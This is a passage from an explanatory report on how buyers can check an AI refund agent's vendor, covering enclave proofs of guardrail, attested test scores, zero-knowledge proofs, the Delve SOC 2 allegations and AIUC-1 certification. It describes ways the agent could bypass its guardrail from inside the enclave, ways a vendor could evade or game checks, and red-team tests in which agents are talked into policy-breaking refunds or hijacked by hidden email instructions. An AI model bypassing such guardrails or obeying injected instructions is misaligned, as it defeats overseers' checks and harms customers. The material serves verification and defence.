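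The vendor puts an open-source guardrail inside an open-source wrapper program, and the enclave hashes both. The vendor's private agent loads afterwards, as a secret input that the hash does not cover. The wrapper gives the agent only one route to a language model and applies the guardrail to all traffic on it, including the agent's tool calls. A customer can therefore confirm, without seeing the agent's instructions, that the guardrail ran. The system does not hide customers' emails from the vendor, which usually relays messages between the customer and the agent anyway.

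The researchers tried it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and chats with people on messaging services. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the wrapper ran in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. The guardrails they tested were Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

The researchers then tampered with the system, changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. The checks caught all 210 changes. This confirms that the software makes the comparisons correctly. Any change to hashed data should change the hash, so a lower score would have meant a bug. The researchers did not try to break into the enclave itself.

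The agent took 25% longer to write its replies in one set of tests and 38% longer in the other, mostly because the enclave encrypts its traffic and sends it through a relay. Signing added about a tenth of a second, and checking a signature took 5 milliseconds. A customer who contacts the agent by email would not notice these delays.

The enclave needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a minimal server that could run OpenClaw without an enclave. Over a year of continuous use, the careful vendor would pay about $1,680 instead of $90. The difference is around 5% of the $30,000 it earns from five customers. The engineering will probably cost more than the server, because enclave platforms often have little documentation and few easy-to-use software libraries.

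### Why a valid proof is not proof of safety

In the researchers' tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe cases and flagged 11% of the safe ones. If a guardrail with the same error rates screened the retailer's 10,000 emails a year, and 100 of them were hostile, it would miss 46 hostile emails and hold up about 1,090 legitimate ones. An employee reviewing the flagged emails would find one attack in every 21. For each of the 46 misses, the vendor could produce a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content, not refund fraud, so the real error rates would differ, but the proof would not show those either.

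A vendor can also defeat its own guardrail. The guardrail has to be open source for the proof to work, so a dishonest vendor can practise on a copy until it finds wording that gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial-news agent that shows a valid proof alongside false advice. The refund vendor has little reason to help thieves, but it may have a reason to make the guardrail hold back fewer emails. If the retailer pays for each email the agent handles without a person, the vendor loses money on every email held back. Jin and colleagues conclude that nobody should advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

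The private agent could also get around the guardrail, because both run inside the same enclave. If the agent can execute commands there, it may be able to bypass the wrapper. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the vendor load only written instructions for the agent, not code.

In Proof-of-Guardrail's demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The agent advises against it and offers a signed document that covers the reply but not the question, which a buyer could easily miss. A vendor could therefore attach the same signed "No" to a different question, and a signed "Refund approved" would be of little use without the email it answered. The full design can sign both the question and the reply, and a buyer should insist on that. The bot also provides the document only when it decides to or when someone asks, so a vendor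 could run the guardrail only for customers who ask.

The refund vendor can avoid the problem of the 54% by choosing a simpler guardrail. A short program in ordinary code could look up the delivery date and the original card, and reject any refund that is late, too large or going to a different card. A limit in the retailer's payment account already covers the amount, but payment accounts usually don't record delivery dates, so an enclave would be most useful for the 30-day rule. The program would still depend on the order records having the correct delivery dates.

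### Tying a test score to a model

A proof that a check ran leaves open how often the agent gets things right. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to sign test results. They start from a standoff between two parties. A model's owner will not give its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a tester, and the tester will not give its questions to the owner, who could train the model on them. Under their protocol, both parties trust an enclave instead:

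1. An enclave starts a published audit program and creates an encryption key, and the platform signs a statement that the key belongs to that program. The owner and the tester check the statement, then encrypt the model and the test with the key and upload them.
2. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the audit program. It releases a single overall score, with a signed statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
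3. When customers use the model later, it runs in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash does not match the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, its score, the customer's prompt and the reply.

If the vendor treated its whole refund agent as the "model", this method would let the retailer test the agent on its 200 old emails without showing them to the vendor, and let the vendor keep its instructions private. If the vendor switched to a cheaper model after the test, the new model's hash would not match.

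The protocol is less effective against a vendor that runs many tests and publishes only the best result. A vendor controls the power and network of its own machine, so it could shut an enclave down before the enclave released a bad score. If the enclave also logged the start of each test, readers could at least see how many runs had no result.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. Nitro Enclaves have no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs language models, so the model ran on an ordinary processor. The researchers stored the model's weights with less precision so that it would fit in memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general knowledge, summaries and toxic language. The speeds and prices below are per token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes.

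| Where the model ran | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, ordinary processor, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, full model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues summarise the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. Their own prices support the first figure, but they show the enclave costing about 48 times as much as the GPU. The 21.7 figure matches the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU. If the refund vendor tested 3,000 cases at 2,000 tokens each, the enclave would cost an affordable $350 or so, but the test would take 38 days on one machine, compared with about eight hours on the GPU.

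The protocol also lets an owner test a compressed model and then sell the full one, with signed proof that the compressed model was made from the full one. The scores in the table suggest that the two can still behave differently, so a buyer should ask for a test of the version it will use.

### Enclaves with GPUs

Newer hardware removes most of the slowdown. Chantasantitam and colleagues built their system on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU that can both work as enclaves. They ran the same general-knowledge test on an uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B. The run took 7.7 minutes in the enclave and 7.9 minutes when the system also hashed and signed everything. When the test questions were on an outside disk and the system had to hash each one as it read it, signing raised the time from 7.8 to 8.8 minutes. These figures don't include any time the enclave itself adds, because the comparison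 runs also used one.

Signing a single reply raised the time for one prompt from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mainly because the system first hashed the whole model. In a session of 50 prompts, it hashed the model only once, and the total time rose from 227 to 256 seconds. A refund agent that runs all day could hash its model in the morning and then sign each reply with little delay. In *EnclaveX* (2026), getting a signed statement that covered both the processor and the GPU took about 1.2 seconds.

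### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation produced a certain result, and it keeps chosen inputs secret. The model's owner first publishes a short fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment, which prevents the owner from changing them later. The owner then writes the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and answers random challenges about them. An owner who had skipped or altered the calculation would almost certainly fail these challenges. The buyer has to trust the mathematics, but doesn't have to trust a chip maker or cloud company.

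*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prove a test score this way. The model's owner proves that each test answer came from weights with a particular hash, then combines these proofs into one for the whole score. A customer who later doubts a reply can challenge the owner to prove that the same weights produced it. This proof takes a long time to compute, but the owner can send the reply without waiting for it.

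Challenges also let the customer check a sample of replies instead of all of them. If a vendor secretly used a worse model for 10% of its replies, 30 random challenges would have a 96% chance of catching at least one of those replies. This works only if the vendor can't predict which replies the customer will pick.

South and colleagues could prove results only for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a leading system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, but only 2.4 seconds to check the proof. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving one pass takes nearly 15 minutes, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

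Proofs are getting faster, partly because newer systems prove something narrower. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers an auditor's check on a finished model. For a 512-token challenge, the proof took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, so a model about 100 times larger took only about eight times as long. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* goes further and checks only a few randomly chosen paths through the model. The owner commits to the whole calculation in 6 milliseconds and the customer checks the sample in 12, but a cheat is more likely to pass any single check than with a full proof.

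The fastest reported figures come from Attestable, a startup that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. It reported proofs at 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, on a single H100. That would be ample for a refund agent that gets 27 emails a day. However, *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis by the consultancy noze, points out that the company had not named its proof system or published a security analysis of it. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell how hard the proofs would be to forge.

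Zero-knowledge proofs share one weakness with enclaves. Xia and colleagues warn that an owner can keep a model's advertised size but choose weights that make most of it do nothing. The proof remains valid, although the customer pays for a large model and gets the work of a small one. This matters less if the proof ties the same weights to a score on a test the customer cares about, such as how well the model follows the retailer's refund policy.

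### When the model runs somewhere else

All these methods work best for someone who has the model's weights, but most small vendors rent their models. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 ran outside the enclave, and so did Llama Guard, which they rented through the OpenRouter service. The signed hash therefore covered the code that sent text to Llama Guard and acted on the answer, but the customer had to trust an outside company to run the real Llama Guard. The wrapper can check a service's security certificate to confirm that it has reached the right company, but it cannot verify which model that company uses.

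The refund vendor could rent a GPU enclave and run an open model in it. Even the ordinary GPU in Schnabl and colleagues' comparison cost $0.89 an hour. Running it continuously for a year would cost about $7,800, a quarter of what the careful vendor earns from five customers. The vendor would also give up the strongest models, whose weights are not for sale.

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) propose a cheaper partial fix called a web proof, a record of an encrypted internet connection that a notary service signs. It shows that the model provider's server sent a given reply, so the vendor cannot invent or edit one. They report that some developers have already impersonated their own agents to make money. Model calls with web proofs usually took less than three times as long as calls without them, which is tolerable for email. But the vendor can still hold back replies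 it does not like, and the customer still has to trust the provider about which model it ran.

Model providers could close this gap by running their models in enclaves and giving customers the signed statements. According to noze, Google described such a system in November 2025, and Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published an early sketch of one in June 2025. Google's system compares each machine with the company's "internal reference values" before giving it credentials. That protects Google from running altered software by mistake, but a retailer would need reference values that it or someone it trusts could look up.

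### Trusting the chip maker and the cloud

Hardware attestation replaces trust in a five-person vendor with trust in Amazon, Intel or Nvidia. This usually benefits the retailer, because these companies have far more to lose from a forged signature than they could gain from a furniture shop's refunds. If the vendor rents its servers from Amazon, the retailer already depends on Amazon.

The hardware can fail even if its maker is honest. Researchers have published attacks that broke some enclaves, including attacks by people with physical access to the machine. noze notes that Nvidia lists sophisticated physical attacks as outside the H100's protection, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude them too. A vendor that keeps the machine in its own office has the access and time to attempt one, so its signed statements deserve less trust than those from a machine in a large company's data centre.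 Location alone is not enough to establish trust, because someone who extracts the signing key from one machine may be able to sign false statements about programs that the machine never ran.

The signed document also identifies the platform's firmware, so a customer can reject versions with known vulnerabilities. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each reader can rely on whichever maker they trust. But every enclave then holds a copy of the secret model and questions, so an attacker needs to break only one to steal them.

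### Who could check for the buyer

The furniture retailer's IT manager can have a computer compare the hashes for 10,000 emails a year, which takes under a minute of processing time in total. Deciding which hash to accept is harder, because somebody has to read the wrapper and the guardrail, judge whether they do what the vendor says, and build them to get the expected hash.

One reviewer can do this for all of a vendor's customers, who could share the cost. In the protocol from Chantasantitam and colleagues, a trusted authority can supply the reference values, and anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures. A shared open-source guardrail would also spread the cost over many vendors. Jin and colleagues expect researchers and developers to work out together which guardrails count as good practice, since most users will never judge one themselves.

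A payment company would be well placed to run the automatic check, because every refund passes through it. It could refuse any refund without a valid signed statement. A simpler arrangement would be to control which program gets the key needed to issue refunds, instead of checking each refund. Anthropic and Pattern Labs sketched a scheme in which a separate server releases secret keys only to a machine whose measurements match the approved ones. If the payment company, or an IT contractor that the retailer hires, kept the refund key on such a server, only the approved program could get it. The vendor could not quietly switch the guardrail off, because the altered program could not get the key to issue refunds. The reviewer would have to confirm in the code that the approved program never passes the key on.

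The retailer could test this arrangement without understanding hashes by asking the vendor to change one line of the guardrail and try a refund on a dummy order. The refund should fail. Even if the vendor is fixing a security flaw, the new version has a new hash, and the agent cannot issue refunds until the reviewer approves it. The vendor can make such delays rare by keeping the program in the enclave short and leaving the agent's instructions outside the hash, as Proof-of-Guardrail does, but then it can rewrite those instructions without anyone noticing.

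## Delve and SOC 2: an auditor's report on the vendor

A signed record of which code ran doesn't show the furniture retailer whether the vendor's former employees can still log in to its servers. Finding that out requires someone to examine the vendor's staff and routines, usually an accountant in American software sales. The accountant's SOC 2 report is the safety document a small vendor is most likely to have. In March 2026, anonymous customers of a compliance startup called Delve alleged that hundreds of these reports came from a template.

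### How the report is made

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria, and the reports date from 2011, according to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows*. The five categories of criteria are security, availability, confidentiality, privacy, and "processing integrity", meaning whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Security is standard, and the vendor decides whether to add the others.

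The criteria set goals and leave the company to choose its own measures, called controls. To meet a criterion about restricting access, a five-person vendor might write, "We close a departing employee's accounts within one working day." The AICPA publishes "points of focus", which suggest what controls might address. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company doesn't have to address every point. The company and its auditor judge whether the controls meet the criteria overall. A small company can meet some criteria with a simpler structure than a large one.

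Only a licensed firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) may sign a SOC 2 report. It contains the auditor's opinion, a statement by the vendor's managers that the report is accurate, a description of the system, and a list of controls with the auditor's tests and results. The managers write the description and the controls, but the auditor must design the tests and reach the conclusions independently.

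In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are well designed as of one date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. For the rule about departing employees, a Type I auditor would read the policy and check that the vendor had a way to carry it out. A Type II auditor would also get a list of everyone who left during the period and check when their accounts were closed.

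If a control operates often, the auditor tests a sample. Suppose the vendor made 400 software changes in a year, each requiring a second engineer's approval, and the auditor checks 25. If 20 of the 400 changes lacked approval, there is about a 27% chance that the sample contains none of them. If 80 lacked approval, the chance is about 0.3%. The sample will expose frequent lapses, but it may well miss occasional ones.

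When the auditor finds an unapproved change, they list it in the report as an exception. The vendor can still get a clean ("unqualified") opinion if its controls as a whole meet the criteria. If they fall short in some important respect, the auditor qualifies the opinion. A few exceptions with sensible explanations can make a report more believable, because they show that the auditor checked.

The vendor pays the auditor and chooses what the report covers. It can get a report on its older scheduling product and leave out the refund agent. It can also exclude the companies it relies on, such as its cloud host and its model provider, and refer readers to those companies' own reports.

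### Why buyers ask for it, and what it costs

A vendor can give the same SOC 2 report to every customer instead of letting each one inspect its systems, which helped make the report a default demand. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes purchasing departments that demand a report and then don't investigate further. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Scytale, a compliance company, sent an LED truck around New York Tech Week to warn startups that their next customer would ask for a SOC 2 report. The campaign doesn't show how many sales startups lose for lack of a report, but Scytale probably wouldn't have paid for the truck if customers weren't asking for one.

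Few audit firms publish their prices, but a small software company might pay roughly $10,000 to $30,000 for a Type II audit, and often a similar amount for compliance software and outside help. The first report usually takes six months to a year. The company spends a few months writing policies and fixing gaps, then at least three months following the policies and collecting evidence, and the auditor needs several weeks at the end.

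Compliance platforms reduce this work. They supply template policies, connect to a company's cloud accounts and collect evidence for the auditor, such as a list of who has access to what. This is legitimate as long as the auditor decides what to test and whether the evidence is good enough.

### What the leaked reports contained

Delve sold such a platform. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023, and it went through the startup program Y Combinator. In 2025 it raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation. LiteLLM was a customer, and Context.ai reportedly was too. A breach at a customer does not show that its audit was false, since companies with sound audits also get hacked.

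In December 2025 an anonymous email told Delve's customers that a spreadsheet linking to hundreds of their audit reports had been open to the public. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Kaushik confirmed the leak but told customers that their reports were still valid. Some customers compared notes and published their findings the following March under the name DeepDelver. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files, most of them drafts. The same clumsy sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494.

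Chio and others describe the 493 reports as nearly identical. The count shows only that the reports share certain sentences, although DeepDelver adds that customers typically contributed just a signature, a short company description and two diagrams. Shared wording is also weak evidence of fraud. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* argues that reports will overlap because companies working to the same criteria adopt the same standard controls. That is a fair point about the list of controls, since hundreds of small companies renting the same cloud services may need much the same protections.

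It is a poor explanation for identical test results. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the control for security incidents because there had been none, and all left out the same verb. They also all stated that there had been no important staff changes and that no customer had left. If each company had a 1% chance of a reportable incident during the period, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about 7%. But if each had even a 10% chance of losing a customer, the chance that none of them lost one would be about 1 in 700 billion.

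DeepDelver found drafts that already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the customer had described its system. In one, somebody had apparently tested the spreadsheet by typing "g" as the company's name, and the document still contained an auditor's report. These passages might have been placeholders for the auditors to replace, so the main dispute is over what changed between the draft and the final report. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports for two companies and found no change except a digital signature. It asserts that the same was true of the rest.

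The group also alleges that, as evidence for the reports, Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place and recorded security training for employees who had done none. It says Delve let customers publish a web page listing their security measures before they had done any work, and that more than half the measures on the page for the group's own company did not exist.

Delve denied faking anything. It said the minutes and policies were templates that customers were responsible for correcting. It also said that it issues no reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and give the opinions. DeepDelver alleges that those auditors simply signed what Delve sent them, and names Accorp as the main SOC 2 firm. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate, but the denial does not explain how Accorp's licence number came to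 appear in the leaked drafts.

### What happened next

Y Combinator's chief executive said the firm asked Delve to leave because of a breakdown of trust (Hills, *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*). Kocalar described it as "parting ways", according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). LiteLLM moved to a competitor, Vanta, according to *Delve Technologies*, a profile on the jobs site Simplify.

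Delve's second statement was less defiant than its first. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. Delve dropped some audit firms, offered all active customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and stopped "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". Kaushik still called the posts a smear campaign and blamed an attacker who had signed up under false pretences and copied company data.

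Even if an attacker stole the reports, that has no bearing on their accuracy. Delve's changes are more informative. A company that believed all its reports were sound might still offer free audits to calm its customers, but Delve also dropped audit firms for failing to meet its standards, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier description of them as established and independent. None of this proves that Delve or the auditors committed fraud. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit, criminal charge or action against an auditor's licence over the reports appears to be public.

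In February, a month before DeepDelver's post, the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, ran an article on audit firms that accept customers from compliance platforms. *Promises of ‘Fast and Easy’ Threaten SOC Credibility* warned that a firm's independence comes into question if the firm accepts an unrealistic deadline or the platform promises a favorable result. In April, the magazine's *SOC Engagements* added that any deal restricting an auditor's power to set the scope, obtain evidence or report problems could also threaten independence.

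In May the AICPA turned to peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm check the quality of its audits. An AICPA vice president said in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some firms were relying too heavily on platforms. According to CertPro, new guidance encourages reviewers to examine several SOC 2 audits at firms that produce many of them. Since June the AICPA has also sent firms an annual questionnaire about the kinds of work they do. Maner Costerisan's *Peer Review Newsletter* describes the questionnaire as short and simple.

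### Why a bad report can go unnoticed

Each buyer normally sees one vendor's report, where the sentence "no customers left during the period" looks unremarkable. It looks absurd when 259 reports contain it, but only someone who compares many reports can notice the repetition. A peer reviewer who reads a single SOC 2 report from each audit firm would miss it too, which is a good reason for the new guidance.

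Firms also need a peer review only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so a firm that signs 500 reports a year could sign 1,500 between reviews. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver, a CPA, compares the Delve allegations with the case of BF Borgers, an accounting firm that audited public companies. Inspectors found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits they examined, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission eventually charged the firm with fabricating audit records connected to more than 1,500 filings. Public-company auditors have a dedicated inspector, but Oliver thinks it is much less clear who oversees the firms that write SOC 2 reports for private companies.

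The vendor wants a clean report quickly, and an auditor that is strict may lose the vendor's business. A platform that sends an audit firm hundreds of customers has far more influence over the firm than any one customer does. KPMG advises companies to check whether an audit firm is independent of the platform they use, and cites self-interest and undue influence as the most common threats to that independence.

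The prices that DeepDelver reports would pay for little careful work. The author's company got Delve's quote down from $15,000 to $6,000, which included an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. The author says the company received only an automated scan. A director of a certification firm offered the author both a SOC 2 and an ISO 27001 audit for less than $2,000. At $150 an hour, that would pay for about 13 hours of work across both audits.

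Customers also can't use a report to tell careful vendors from careless ones if it is cheap enough for both to buy. A $6,000 report costs a vendor with five customers $1,200 per customer, far below the $14,000 that would deter the careless vendor in the earlier example, so every vendor would buy one. An honest audit costs a vendor with poor security more than one with good security, because the first has to fix its systems before it can get a clean report. If the auditor approves everyone, the vendor with poor security avoids that extra cost.

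Buyers could restore some of the reports' value by reading them. DeepDelver found that quite a few large customers just ticked a box, but others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The company could not answer them honestly and lost several deals. It had already sent other customers questionnaire answers that it knew were false. Many vendors may have trusted their reports in good faith, but IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that they too could face legal trouble if the audits were flawed.

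### What a buyer can check in an hour

The furniture retailer should ask for the full report, because a logo on a website contains nothing to check. Vendors usually share reports under a confidentiality agreement. The IT manager can first look up the audit firm's licence with the state board of accountancy. According to SOC 2 Auditors, AICPA membership is voluntary and does not entitle a firm to issue SOC 2 reports. The manager can then email the firm, using an address from the state's register or the firm's own website, to ask whether it issued this report.

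Checking the firm's peer review takes a few more minutes. Many results are public, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) used 24,041 of these records to study 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. The possible results are pass, pass with deficiency and fail. *How Does AICPA Peer Review Affect SOC 2 Audit Firm Quality?* (SOC 2 Auditors) recommends reading what a deficiency was about, since poor SOC work matters more to a buyer than poor records of staff training. A pass is little help if the review looked only at other kinds of audit.

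The retailer should then compare the report's scope with what it is buying. The description should name the refund agent and the servers it runs on, and the opinion should state the type, the period and the categories. Most of the leaked reports covered only security. One, for a subsidiary of a Nasdaq-listed company, purportedly covered all five categories, but DeepDelver found tests for security alone. The report should also list what the vendor expects its customers to do, such as limiting the permissions they grant. If the retailer doesn't do these things, the auditor's opinion may not hold for it.

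The test results take longest to read, but the IT manager can search them for "exception" and "could not be tested" and compare those passages with what the retailer already knows. If the vendor introduced a new head of engineering in May, a report for January to June should not state that no key staff changed. The manager can also compare the report with another supplier's. Similar controls are normal, but it is a warning sign if the auditor's conclusions contain the same spelling mistake in both reports.

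Finally, the report may be out of date. If its period ended on 30 June and the retailer reads it in December, no auditor has examined the five months since. Vendors often cover this gap with a bridge letter, which states that nothing important has changed since the period ended. The letter is only the vendor's own claim, but it is still worth having because, if it is untrue, the vendor has made a specific false statement in writing.

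An hour of these checks would catch a forged report, an unlicensed auditor, the wrong product and careless copying, but not an auditor who made up a different plausible report for each customer. The retailer can also ask the vendor who chose the auditor and what evidence the auditor requested. A vendor that went through a real audit will remember the requests.

### What a sound report says about the agent

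The SOC 2 criteria have no section on AI. As of August 2026, auditors were still using the 2017 criteria, with points of focus that the AICPA revised in 2022 (Tevora, 2026). In October the AICPA proposed new criteria, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). In November it proposed changes to how a company must describe its system (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Separately, the AICPA and a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, are piloting a certificate for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

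A standard security report would therefore cover some of the refund agent's risks and miss others:

| What might go wrong | What the auditor would normally examine |
|---|---|
| The agent refunds a wardrobe on day 31 | Nothing |
| A line hidden in an email makes the agent send money to a stranger | Perhaps whether the vendor commissioned a penetration test, but not whether the testers tried to hijack the agent |
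| The vendor moves to a cheaper model and the agent makes more mistakes | Whether somebody tested and approved the change, but not the new error rate |
| A former engineer keeps a copy of the retailer's payment key | Whether the vendor removes departing employees' access and replaces shared keys |
| A thief steals customers' access tokens from the vendor | How the vendor protects its servers, detects break-ins and warns customers |

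A clean opinion from an honest auditor can therefore help the retailer tell secure vendors from insecure ones, but it provides almost no evidence of how the agent treats customers.

The report is still useful, because ordinary security failures, such as LiteLLM's uncancelled key and Context.ai's late discovery of the stolen tokens, decided the outcome of both breaches described earlier. Access control, change management and incident response are the core of a SOC 2 audit. If a vendor logged 40 security tasks in a period and left one unfinished, an auditor who sampled 25 would have a 62.5% chance of picking it. But the audit must cover the right period. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule the same week as the October attack, so a report on the first half of the year would not have covered the change.

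Vendors write their own controls, so a vendor could also use the existing criteria by adding the processing integrity category and committing to a rule such as "Before each release we run 500 saved refund requests, and we do not release the agent if more than one fails." At the earlier estimate of 23 cents a case, each run would cost about $115. A Type II auditor would pick a sample of releases and check that the vendor ran the test, recorded the result and held back any version that failed. This would make it much harder for the vendor to skip the test or quietly drop a bad result. The auditor might not judge whether the 500 requests resembled the retailer's own, so the retailer should supply some of them.

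An accountant can also check the agent's work without a full audit, through an engagement called agreed-upon procedures. The parties agree on the exact steps, and the accountant carries them out and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. *AI Accuracy*, by Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells this service, recommends it for AI products on the grounds that SOC reports do not test a model's logic or bias. The method would suit the refund agent. The accountant could draw 100 decisions at random from the vendor's 3,000 test cases, compare each with the retailer's policy and the order records, and report how many the vendor had graded wrongly. The accountant would need no knowledge of language models, and the retailer could read the result in a minute.

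## AIUC-1: a certificate for the agent itself

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that covers much of what a SOC 2 audit leaves out, such as hijacking and refunds that break the rules. A vendor that meets it gets a certificate for a particular product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the standard and issues the certificates, and it also arranges insurance for certified agents. One of its founders came from Anthropic and the other from METR, a research group that tests AI models. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Fortune (2025).

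### What the standard requires

The full text of the standard appears with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, in July 2026. Its 51 requirements fall into six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Each requirement has more specific controls. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 130 controls, half mandatory and half optional. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents and holds the certificate. The requirements that apply depend on what an agent can do, so a voice agent has to meet some that an email agent does not. AIUC revises the standard every quarter.

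To meet requirement D004, a vendor must appoint outside experts to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. The testers look for unauthorized actions, access to restricted information and decisions outside the agent's job. With the refund agent, for example, a tester might ask for a refund on day 31 or a refund to a stranger's card. The tests follow a risk taxonomy, which is a list of risks that the vendor draws up. The vendor must choose testers with relevant technical skills and record their qualifications and independence. It also records what the testers covered, what they found, what it fixed and how long the fixes took.

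A vendor can meet requirement E002 with documents alone. It must write a plan for outputs that seriously harm customers, name the people responsible, and set out how it will put things right, with help from lawyers, publicists or insurers if necessary. The plan should cover how the vendor will tell customers what happened, explain its corrections and follow up, with an executive's approval for major incidents. It should also assign staff to immediate steps, such as freezing the system or suppressing its outputs. The two supplementary controls are defining the kinds of harmful output, ideally with examples, and arranging outside help. A five-person company could meet E002 with a few pages. An auditor can confirm that the plan exists, but not that staff will follow it in an incident.

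Some of the protections a retailer would want most are optional, including a way for users to pause or stop the agent and a system that flags high-risk outputs for a person to review. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control. Transaction limits are a main control, but AIUC-1 gives no amounts, so it doesn't rule out a cap of $50,000 a day for an agent that needs $2,000.

The standard also has no pass mark. It sets how often testers must attack an agent but not how many attacks may succeed. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to job seekers, says AIUC-1 has "specific pass/fail gates", but its example, a test at least every quarter, is a testing schedule rather than a threshold for passing. Limebear writes that the process produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk, but no certified company appears to have published its rates.

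### From scope to certificate

UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, announced its certificate in March 2026. It submitted three products: a tool for building agents, an assistant called Autopilot, and a program that extracts data from documents. It also chose its auditor, Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited for this work.

The process usually starts with a gap assessment, in which AIUC compares the product with the standard and then helps the vendor fix any gaps. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said in *The Trust Gap in AI*, a Security & GRC Decoded podcast interview, that companies often need six months to get ready. Certification then takes about eight weeks.

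AIUC spends the first four weeks on tests. Its staff work out what the agent can do and what might go wrong, write scenarios, run them and grade the results. They also inspect the product to see which guardrails the vendor has set up. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* reports more than 2,000 scenarios for its three products. In the remaining four weeks, the auditor reviews the vendor's policies and technical evidence and writes a report. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

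The vendor receives a report of about 100 pages that includes the test results, and it can share this report with customers. The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter and adds the new results to the report, and an auditor reviews the other evidence again each year.

An agent can fail tests at first and still get the certificate. *Why You Should Join* describes a support agent that testers talk into giving a full refund against policy. The vendor tightens the refund tool, and AIUC repeats the failed cases until the agent passes. This improves the agent, but the final score can mislead customers. Suppose the agent fails 30 of 1,000 attacks, and the vendor fixes only those 30. The agent then passes all 1,000, yet nearly 30 of 1,000 new attacks might still succeed. A buyer should therefore ask for the results of both the first and last runs.

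### Who holds one, and what it costs

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* names ElevenLabs as the first company to get the certificate. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category on average. Even if an agent passed all the tests in a category of that size, its failure rate there could be as high as 0.7% by the 3/*n* rule. ElevenLabs has not published how many tests its agents failed.

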